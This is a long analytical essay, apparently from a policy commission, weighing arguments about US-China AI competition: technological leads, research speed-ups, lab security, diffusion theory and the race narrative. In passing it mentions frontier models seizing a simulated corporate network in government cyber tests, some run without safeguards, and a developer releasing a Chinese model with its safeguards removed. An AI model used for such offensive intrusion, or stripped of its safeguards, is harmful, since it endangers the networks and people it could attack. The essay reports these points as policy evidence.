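In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main example of how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, early stealth and similar technology. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades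 of military research in that time. He argues that such a lead might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, if better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of decades can decide a war. But the coalition's lead was in equipment it had already built, with crews who knew how to use it. If a model designs a better sensor, someone still has to build it and install it on a ship. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap, but China is strongest in manufacturing. The commission's own research paper, *Two Loops*, warns that China's open models and its manufacturing reinforce each other, and that American rivals may find this hard to copy even if their models score better on benchmarks.

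Cyberattack is a better test of the claim, because a model can attack a network without anyone building a factory. In the July tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, described earlier, the strongest American models took over the simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 did so once. Even in a simulation, this ability is clearly useful to an intelligence service. The laboratories' claims about cyber power are therefore better supported than their claims about drones and submarines.

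These results have a wide margin of error, though, because each model had only ten attempts. By a standard 95 percent confidence interval, a model that finished once could have a true success rate as high as 45 percent, and one that finished six times could have a rate as low as 26 percent. The average number of steps each model completed is better evidence of a real gap. The American models were also tested without their safeguards, which is how a government or a thief would run them. A simulation can't show how often an attack would succeed against a military network whose defenders also have AI.

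There is less evidence about other kinds of power. An OpenAI paper from February 2026 named scientific discovery, planning in complex strategic competition and awareness of events as capabilities that shape statecraft. These are plausible sources of power, but naming them doesn't show how much a better model adds. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that superintelligence would transform geopolitics, but cautions in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is "not a given" and that new capabilities are hard to predict.

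### How an advantage could compound

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a year or two to become a military gap of decades because he assumes that AI will speed up research, including research on AI itself. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run vast numbers of copies, and each generation of AI would help build the next. He calls this an intelligence explosion and expects it to produce a decade of advances in a year.

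How far the leader pulls ahead depends on the size of that speed-up. Suppose that two countries progress at the same pace, one some months behind the other, and that each speeds up by the same factor when it reaches a certain model. The leader moves at the faster pace until the follower reaches that model too. By then, the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is the original lead multiplied by the speed-up.

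| Speed-up in research | Gap from a lead of 6.5 months | Gap from a lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13 months | 4 years |
| 10 times | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 40 times | 22 years | 80 years |

With a tenfold speed-up, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of progress, about the gap in military technology in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner's numbers are therefore consistent, as long as military technology speeds up along with AI research. But 80,000 Hours put the actual lead at about six and a half months, which would require a speed-up of about 40 times to produce the same gap.

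The measured speed-up is far below that. The leading laboratories claim that AI already makes their research faster, but their own findings do not show a sustained doubling of its speed. Besides writing code, researchers have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results, so much faster coding may do little to speed up research as a whole. This could change as models take over more of the other work. When Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) similarly objected that his claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

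In 2024 Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to pull far ahead of Chinese ones because they had stopped publishing their best ideas, provided they kept those ideas from leaking. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger protection of American AI, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That is close to the more recent figure from 80,000 Hours, so there is little sign that American laboratories have pulled away.

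A steady lead in months doesn't rule out compounding. A follower that reaches the same models half a year later gets the same help from them, so the gap in ability can grow while the lead stays constant. Aschenbrenner could also say that the ideas leaked, as he feared. Or AI may not yet have sped up research enough to matter. If leaks explain the steady lead, better security would widen it. If research hasn't sped up much, a state project would be protecting an advantage that nobody has yet seen compound.

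### Companies as guardians

The argument that companies protect their models too little is economic, and it holds up well. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow a laboratory's research by 10 percent. A company that adopts them alone falls behind its American competitors. If every American company adopted them, the country would keep 90 percent of its research speed and protect most of its secrets. No company has a reason to go first, even though all would be better protected if they acted together. This is a clear case of the externality that Ding and Dafoe require of a strategic asset.

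Securing a frontier model means protecting both its weights and what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a new generation of models. Stealing the weights gives a thief a finished model, while stealing the methods lets the thief build better ones. Aschenbrenner thinks those methods could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. They are also easier to lose, because thousands of employees knew them when he was writing and any of them could take a job elsewhere.

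AI companies were far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale in 2024, when it needed at least level 4 to have a chance against the most capable governments. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* uses a different scale. It puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and says that defending against a top state requires level 5, which could take five years of research and heavy investment. Few companies would pay for five years of work that their customers may never notice. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security.

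It is harder to say how much has already leaked. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that key AGI breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. A successful theft would probably stay secret, so a lack of public cases doesn't prove him wrong, but it doesn't support him either. Weak security is a reason to expect theft, but it doesn't show that theft has happened.

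Aschenbrenner's own example of good practice also weakens the claim that only a state can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms protect methods that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation, because their profits depend on secrecy. He thinks AI laboratories could reach that standard without help, and that this would stop ordinary commercial spying but not a full effort by Chinese intelligence. Companies can't run security clearances or threaten people with prison for leaking, and they have little experience of attacks by states. These limits are a strong argument for government help with security, but a weaker one for putting the government in charge of research.

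The claim that companies will sell to anyone fits some companies better than others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Its report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all the evidence. Chip sales raise similar worries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

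But these are suppliers of chips and data. A laboratory that keeps its weights private has good commercial reasons not to give them to a competitor, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a small group of users before the government gave it any orders. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. The state has more reason to watch for unintended leaks from laboratories, including through distillation, than to worry that they will sell their best models to Beijing.

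### States stepping in

The prediction that governments would intervene has held up best. Aschenbrenner wrote that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 as officials saw what AI could do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled access to two models because it feared how foreign military intelligence might use them, and in October Beijing proposed requiring licences to export model weights.

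The intervention looks little like his project, however. The American laboratories haven't merged, and no government team of researchers has moved to a secure site. Washington instead used a private letter, informal requests and a voluntary accord. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes Congress and the president as far from agreement on the government's role. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Even so, Lau and colleagues found it unclear what form any new effort would take, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

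Aschenbrenner answers that the Manhattan Project also started badly. After Einstein's warning in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. In 1941, American officials ignored a British report that found a bomb to be inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same path, with years of muddle and then a sudden mobilisation. This is a fair reading of the history, but it makes his prediction hard to test before 2028, because any amount of muddle can count as the early stage.

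The state may also have less to offer than it did in 1942. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output, or roughly $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* finds this about equal to the yearly investment that private backers had committed to Stargate, a data centre project. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Since investors are already supplying the money, the case for a national project has to rest on the security and control that they are not supplying.

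### Could the state do it without slowing the work?

Supporters of a national project admit that the government's ability to run one is the weakest point in their case. Aschenbrenner says governments have poor incentives and that he isn't confident a state project would be competent. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the government's trouble recruiting AI experts to pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. It also reports that bad procurement and a shortage of classified computing delay or end government AI projects. A secure national project would need far more experts and classified computing.

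The commission's proposed contracts would avoid some of this, since researchers could stay on company salaries, but security requirements would still mean fewer researchers were available. Aschenbrenner's list for the later stages includes data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in sealed rooms, strict separation between teams, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many good researchers would refuse to work that way. Others would probably fail the vetting, since about half of the field's top researchers trained in China.

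Whether tighter security is worth the slower research depends on how much it also slows China. If it slows American research by 10 percent and Chinese research not at all, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in about five and a half years. If it slows Chinese research by more than 10 percent, because Chinese laboratories were relying on stolen or extracted methods, the lead grows. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much they rely on such methods. Whatever the figure, Aschenbrenner is right that laboratories would lose less time by tightening security gradually than by doing it all at once in a crisis.

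Segal objects more broadly that the United States needs strong relationships with its laboratories, and that politicising those relationships or overstepping would slow innovation. His main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Supporters of a national project can reply that clear contract terms, settled in advance, would prevent such disputes. That may be so, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were already working together when they disagreed over who decides what the model may do.

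### Power in one place

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought object that a single state project would concentrate too much power. When there are several laboratories, competition limits what any one company can do, and a government that wants to misuse AI has to persuade or compel more than one firm. Merging the laboratories would remove both checks. Whoever controlled the project might then have far better AI than anyone else in the country, including the courts and the opposition.

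Aschenbrenner sees a greater danger in private control than in government control. The American military could already seize power, he says, but laws, courts and habits that have lasted for centuries, such as generals refusing illegal orders, prevent it. But the laboratories' own governance schemes "collapsed the first time they were tested". When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the 2024 interview whether Microsoft's chief executive could order engineers to break into the president's computer, Aschenbrenner replied that the company would be shut down. He doesn't think that would hold for a company with superintelligence, because it could act without the cooperation of its human staff.

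This last argument also applies to a government. Generals can block an illegal order by refusing it, because it needs people to carry it out. If AI does the work, a president who controls the project depends on far fewer people, which weakens one of the old safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on. He makes the same point about dictators, who he fears could use robot soldiers to rule without risk of a coup. He has shown that private control is dangerous, but not that one state project would be safer than several companies under public supervision.

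The safeguards would have to be new. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts that Congress empowers to approve or block new training runs, along with thresholds at which work must stop, specialised internal audits and protected channels for staff who object. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, since Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project. These protections are sensible, but a project built for secrecy and speed would strain all of them. They would also need Congress to do its part, and Baird calls the present Congress unprepared. She would require independent reviewers inside the companies now and set up a commission to work out the rest. This would provide some public control without putting every laboratory under one command.

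Supporters also argue that a lead makes development safer. Aschenbrenner reasons that if the United States is two years ahead, it can stop for six months when a system behaves strangely, but it can't if it is only two months ahead. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. That is a reason to prefer American ownership, but it doesn't make the system easier to control. A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to use some of it to slow down, which a project set up to win a race will find difficult. Such a project could also provoke the rival to attack it, as the theory of mutual sabotage predicts. The argument may also overstate the race, since Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not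 aiming for AGI.

Segal also warns that if Washington treats the best models as weapons, countries that use them will wonder when they might lose access. Aschenbrenner's plan for this is to pool resources with close allies, as Roosevelt and Churchill did with nuclear research, and offer everyone else peaceful uses in exchange for staying out of the race. Amodei's is to share the benefits with a widening circle of countries that support the democracies. These offers work only if other governments believe them. The order of June 2026 applied to every foreign national, so British and Japanese customers lost Fable on the same evening as everyone else, and their governments could reasonably question the value of a place in the coalition.

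## The case that wide adoption matters more than owning the best model

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both care most about who has the best model. Other scholars and officials think the country whose firms, hospitals and government offices use AI the most will gain more, even if another country's models are a few months better. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology can improve work in almost every industry, but only after people have learned to use it and reorganised their work around it.

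### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, who devised the test for strategic assets with Allan Dafoe, set out this view most fully in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a general-purpose technology benefits many industries at once, though often only after decades. He disputes an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industry, or "leading sector", and collecting the profits until rivals catch up. Ding thinks those profits are too narrow and short-lived to change the ranking of the great powers.

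Who gains most then depends on what Ding calls diffusion capacity. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) defines this as a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations after they first appear, as distinct from its ability to make breakthroughs. Diffusion capacity depends mostly on having many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a particular factory or office, and universities that work closely with industry.

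A country could gain more from wide adoption than from owning the best model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country's model raises output by 12 percent wherever people use it well, but only a tenth of its economy does so. Its total output rises by 1.2 percent. A rival's weaker model adds only 8 percent, but two-fifths of the rival's economy uses it well, so its total output rises by 3.2 percent. To match that without wider use, the first country would need a model that added 32 percent.

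Ding's historical cases follow this pattern. In the first Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain taught applied mechanics to a much broader part of society. In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led in chemicals and American machinery was not the world's most sophisticated, but American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. By 1907 the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. The Soviet Union later did a great deal of advanced research, but its planners struggled to get the results into ordinary factories. Ding told ChinaTalk that America's more decentralised system helped it win the Cold War.

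Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. In the 1980s it took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and American lists of "critical technologies" from those years reflect a widespread fear that it would overtake the United States. It never did, according to Ding, because American firms spread computers through the rest of the economy faster, helped by far more people trained in software.

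These are only a few cases, and each has other possible explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market, for example, and Japan's property and stock bubble burst in the early 1990s. Daniel Drezner titled his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews to which Ding also contributed. Politics matters for AI because governments can interfere with a rival's adoption, and a country can't spread AI through its economy if it lacks the chips to run it.

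According to Ding's theory, a state gains little by guarding the leading sector, and it loses if doing so slows adoption at home. The June 2026 order slowed adoption at home because American firms also lost access to Fable. A few more orders like that would give those firms a good reason not to build their work around the best American models. Ding also warns against locking a country into one technological path, which is a risk for any single national project.

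### Selling American models abroad

The commercial version of this view is that the United States should sell its AI as widely as possible so that other countries come to rely on it. Customers who have trained their staff and written their software around American products will find switching costly, and their payments help fund the next models. The Trump administration adopted this approach in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as a shift from restricting China's access to technology towards competing for dominance of the global AI ecosystem.

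Supporters of exports also talk about diffusion, but they want other countries to depend on American suppliers, while Ding is concerned with a country's own productivity. Taken strictly, his theory implies that the buyers gain most from exports, because they become more productive. Exports strengthen the United States only through revenue, shared standards and the leverage that comes with dependence.

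Some Chinese scholars make the same argument for China. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng of Renmin University urges Beijing to secure markets in the countries between the two powers "at the lowest possible cost, even at a loss if necessary". Di is in frequent contact with government officials, though his advice isn't policy. Cheap open-weight models suit this strategy. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) finds that African developers choose models for practical reasons, namely affordability, access and "agency". She argues that Washington is missing this race for adoption.

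American AI exports appeal to Washington because they make buyers dependent on the United States, but that dependence also deters buyers. A Kenyan company that uses a closed American model has to trust that the Commerce Department won't cut off its access. An American open-weight model would remove that worry, but it would also remove Washington's leverage, so the United States will struggle to get both wide adoption and leverage from the same product.

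China's open models don't give Beijing much hold over their users either. Their popularity might still turn Chinese technical choices into industry standards, but recent history suggests that such advantages fade quickly. Meta's Llama models were the standard choice for developers until Alibaba's Qwen overtook them, and developers could probably switch away from Qwen just as easily.

### AI Plus and China's several races

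The adoption view has become popular in Washington partly because many people think Beijing already follows it. The main evidence is AI Plus, a plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 and named after the 2015 Internet Plus programme. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report from Beijing, the plan aims for AI agents and "next-generation intelligent terminals" to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It also aims for China to have moved fully into an AI economy and society by 2035.

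A Foreign Policy article from October 2026, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval, points out that it is unclear what the 70 percent target measures. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as an intelligent terminal, China could get most of the way there as people replace old phones. If the target means that 70 percent of firms rely on agents for real work, it is extremely ambitious. Officials who must report progress have a reason to prefer the easier definition.

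In January 2026 the Chinese government set some more concrete goals to reach by 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 ways of applying them and 1,000 model enterprises to show others how to use them. The same article describes a company in Guangdong that trains a quality-control model on images from its factory cameras and saves more than $140,000 a year. That is a small sum, but if thousands of factories did the same, the savings would matter to the economy. Local governments do much of the work of spreading AI. American Affairs examines how the central government, provinces and cities divide this work and finds no American equivalent.

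Kyle Chan, who told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, gives a fuller account in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He describes races in efficiency, adoption and physical integration:

- **Efficiency** means getting more from fewer chips. Besides activating only part of a model at a time, Chinese laboratories store its numbers with less precision. Alibaba's version of this can halve the memory a model needs. Such methods also let models run outside large data centres, possibly even on personal devices.
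- **Adoption** means giving models away and charging for help with using them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which the company's chief executive called "fast and cheap".
- **Physical integration** means putting AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and robots. ByteDance and ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, though phones like this have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other big apps.

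China is furthest ahead in hardware. According to the Foreign Policy article, its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and it made about 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots. But most industrial robots don't need a frontier model, so these numbers are better evidence of China's manufacturing strength than of its use of AI.

Chan thinks necessity explains part of the strategy. Chinese companies have too few chips and too little money to compete with American firms on computing power, so they compete in other areas. This makes Beijing's intentions hard to judge from its behaviour. A government that didn't believe in AGI would emphasise efficiency and factories, but so might one that wanted AGI and couldn't get the chips. As Chan also told Congress, China is working on every layer of the technology, from chips to applications,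 and that would serve either goal.

Beijing also wants both to spread its models and to control them, and these goals conflict. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping endorsed open source at the World AI Conference in July, then turned next to security and "controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Developers have the same problem. In August, Zhipu held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Within days of their release, another developer had posted a version without the built-in safeguards.

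### Do China's leaders want AGI?

If Beijing secretly wants to reach AGI first, its adoption policy would be a poor guide to the competition. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a believer and a sceptic use evidence up to early 2025 to debate whether China's leaders think AI could surpass people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades, and are acting on that belief.

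People who believe Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) cite commitments such as the State Council's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Sceptics reply that Beijing had narrow uses in mind at the time, such as facial recognition and industrial automation. Believers also cite the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, which called in April 2023 for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Sceptics point out that a couple of months later the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks, and said it was at an early stage. The translation still causes confusion, and CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, by two Georgetown University analysts, starts with it.

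The believer then points to what officials did, citing AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, and meetings between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and both the premier and Xi. The sceptic replies that the local programmes mostly concern health care, city management and self-driving cars, and that Xi meets many company heads. One ministry listed "AGI" alongside the metaverse and planned data centres with 1,024 chips each, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Regulators also made Baidu wait months before it could offer its chatbot to the public, which a government in a hurry would probably not do.

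The believer says that China would build large clusters if export controls didn't stop it. The sceptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small and underused sites. This is the sceptic's best point, because Beijing could have concentrated the chips without help from abroad. The state also spread its money across robotics, new materials and other fields. ChinaTalk finds the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but says that a decision to concentrate resources, along with a change in official rhetoric, would be a reason to reconsider.

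Several Chinese tech leaders, however, say they are aiming for AGI. Liang has said "Our destination is AGI," Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the company's ultimate goal. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes a January 2026 summit in Beijing where senior figures from Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team discussed the path to AGI. Others disagree, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. Talk of AGI also helps attract money. Qian's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* mentions a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners make fun of the hype.

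So Chinese laboratories may be trying to build AGI while their government mainly wants better factories. Some events since the debate bring the laboratories and the government closer together. The state's AI fund was reportedly finalising an investment in DeepSeek in 2026, and the October draft would require licences for the largest models. But one investment is far from a national effort, and a government may license a technology because it fears losing it. The evidence still favours the sceptic, but it is a poor guide to what Beijing would do if a Chinese laboratory came close to AGI, since the government could then take control quickly.

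### Who is ahead in adoption?

Surveys differ on which country uses AI more. The first two rows below come from the 2025 Economist article *China and America are racing to develop the best AI*, and the rest come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2024 | Companies using AI | 50% | About 33% |
| McKinsey, reported April 2025 | People using AI at work | 19% | 12% (North America) |
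| McKinsey, March 2025 | People using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People using it regularly for work | 25% (Greater China) | 15% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's March figures probably don't show a Chinese lead at work. The survey also found that 42 percent of North American respondents used AI both at work and privately, against 31 percent in Greater China. Adding these to the 15 and 25 percent reported for regular work use gives 57 and 56 percent, exactly the totals for all use. The 15 and 25 percent therefore seem to count people who use AI only for work, and overall use at work was about equal.

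Microsoft's much lower percentages cover everyone of working age, so they are a better guide to how far AI has spread. They may miss some Chinese use, since Microsoft sees far less of the Chinese market. Because China has many more people, Microsoft's figures still imply about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States. The number of users matters to a company counting customers, but the share of people using AI matters more for national productivity.

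Suppliers report higher numbers. Baidu says 81 percent of Chinese companies have deployed agents in core work, according to OhmyNews, but Baidu sells AI and may be counting companies that have run only a single trial. The research firm IDC estimated that almost half of China's industrial companies had deployed specialised models or agents by mid-2025. People in China are also more willing to try AI. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

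Chinese open-weight models have done well abroad by some measures. Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models, and the service measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OhmyNews reports that in the week to October 12, DeepSeek handled 35.1 percent of the tokens processed by the 20 busiest models. By late October, Chinese companies had about 69 percent of the traffic among the top 50. Among American companies on the service, Chinese models have handled at least 30 percent of tokens every week since early February.

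However, OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts, and anyone who runs a Chinese model on their own servers, so it can undercount both American and Chinese models. American models still lead in spending on OpenRouter, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week. Developers seem to use Chinese models for large amounts of cheap work and pay for American ones when quality matters more.

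A November 2026 Foreign Affairs article disputes the idea that China is winning at AI adoption, even at home. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, had said in October that China was many steps ahead in using AI in the real economy. According to the article, Chinese hospitals, local governments and state companies adopted DeepSeek quickly in early 2025 but not deeply. Many ran it on separate all-in-one machines without connecting it to the software their staff used every day.

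According to the article, weak digital infrastructure limits AI adoption in China. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times larger. Some small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek had no system to collect the data it needed, and many rural hospitals still keep records on paper. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals can add AI to their existing systems.

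It also finds weaker links in China between research and industry, which are central to Ding's theory. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 34,000 in the United States. But only 38 Chinese universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2023 or 2024, while 150 American universities did. The article adds that central planning can make matters worse. AI Plus lists "global cooperation" among its priorities, and a local official who takes this literally may move money away from health care, where AI already works.

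These are good reasons to doubt that China has the lead, but most of the evidence measures how ready a country is to adopt AI rather than how much it uses it, and some of it is old. The cloud index is from 2022, and the figures on joint research by universities and companies cover 2015 to 2019. When his book appeared, Ding was already arguing in an interview with The Wire China that the United States was better at diffusion. Others disagree. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast from August 2026 is titled *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Most likely, the United States leads in offices, hospitals and other places that run on software, and China leads in factories and consumer devices.

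Policy documents can also make Chinese adoption look stronger than it is. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements, and the 70 percent adoption target is easy to misread this way. China may find it hard to spread AI widely even if its models are free, because serving many users takes chips. In *Foreign Affairs*, Colin Kahl puts the American share of global AI compute at roughly 70 percent and the Chinese share at around 10 percent.

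### When a late adopter has no time

Ding (2023) acknowledged to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The economist Jason Furman draws a similar line in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*. He compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers and almost nobody else. But he makes exceptions for cybersecurity and some advanced research, the uses that most worry supporters of a national project.

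These uses need only a few organisations to adopt the technology before it changes the balance of power. Raising a country's productivity with AI takes years because millions of workers have to use it. An intelligence service needs only a few skilled teams to use a model for cyberattacks, and a laboratory can automate its own research without anyone else adopting the technology. The engineers and technical colleges that Ding emphasises would be little help to a country whose rival had such a model first.

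For ordinary economic uses, a late start matters much less. Suppose one country gets a model now and takes ten years to spread it through the economy, while another gets an equal model 14 months later and takes eight years. The second country finishes ten months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it couldn't closely follow the work of American labs. Even that delay is short compared with the time factories and hospitals need to change how they work.

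Cyberattacks leave less time, but adoption still matters for defence. A government can attack with one model, while hospitals, banks and power companies each have to fix their own weaknesses. They could do this faster in a country where many organisations know how to use AI. The danger is greatest in the months when only one side has a model that can find these weaknesses, and a late adopter may suffer serious damage before its defenders catch up.

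Automated research is the most serious problem for the adoption view, because a late adopter might never catch up. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that people who put the frontier first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard for rivals to copy. The adoption view holds only if at least one of these assumptions is wrong. So far followers have copied quickly, but they could learn from released models. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own research, there would be much less to copy and nothing for the rest of the economy to adopt.

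Researchers could test much of this. Many American companies now use Chinese open models, so economists could compare their results with those of similar companies that pay for the newest closed ones. If the two groups do about equally well, a few months' lead is worth little to the economy. In cybersecurity, researchers could check whether defenders can fix most of the weaknesses a new model finds before attackers elsewhere get a model as good. For research, they could track how many months Chinese models trail as AI does more of the work in American laboratories. If that gap grows by more than chip controls and secrecy can explain, the advantage has begun to compound, and Ding's history would be a poor guide to the future.

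## The case that calling AI an asset creates the race

Supporters of a national project and supporters of wide adoption disagree about how the United States should compete with China, but other critics think both assume a contest that Americans largely invented. These critics argue that American companies promoted the idea of a race to AGI because it was useful to them, that Washington adopted it, and that the resulting policies may now push Beijing into a race it hadn't planned to join. There is much stronger evidence that companies promoted the idea for their own benefit than that American policy is pushing Beijing to race.

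Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, has done much to develop this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke say that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. They accept that the two countries will be rivals in AI for now, but reject the narrower claim that both governments are pursuing the same goal.

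A spring 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, doubts that the AI race has a finish line, because AI improves continuously and no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that such a race would not be worth running.

### A story with many uses

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation by Transformer, gives the most detailed account of who promoted the idea. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a longer paper that the investigation's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set its 2030 goal for AI. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan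 Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Others have since used the rivalry to ask for quite different things:

| Who | The argument about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI's Alexandr Wang | China spends three times as much on AI | More military use of AI |
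| A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 30 mentions of China in one policy filing | Data centres and looser copyright rules, among other things |
| Anthropic's Dario Amodei | China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

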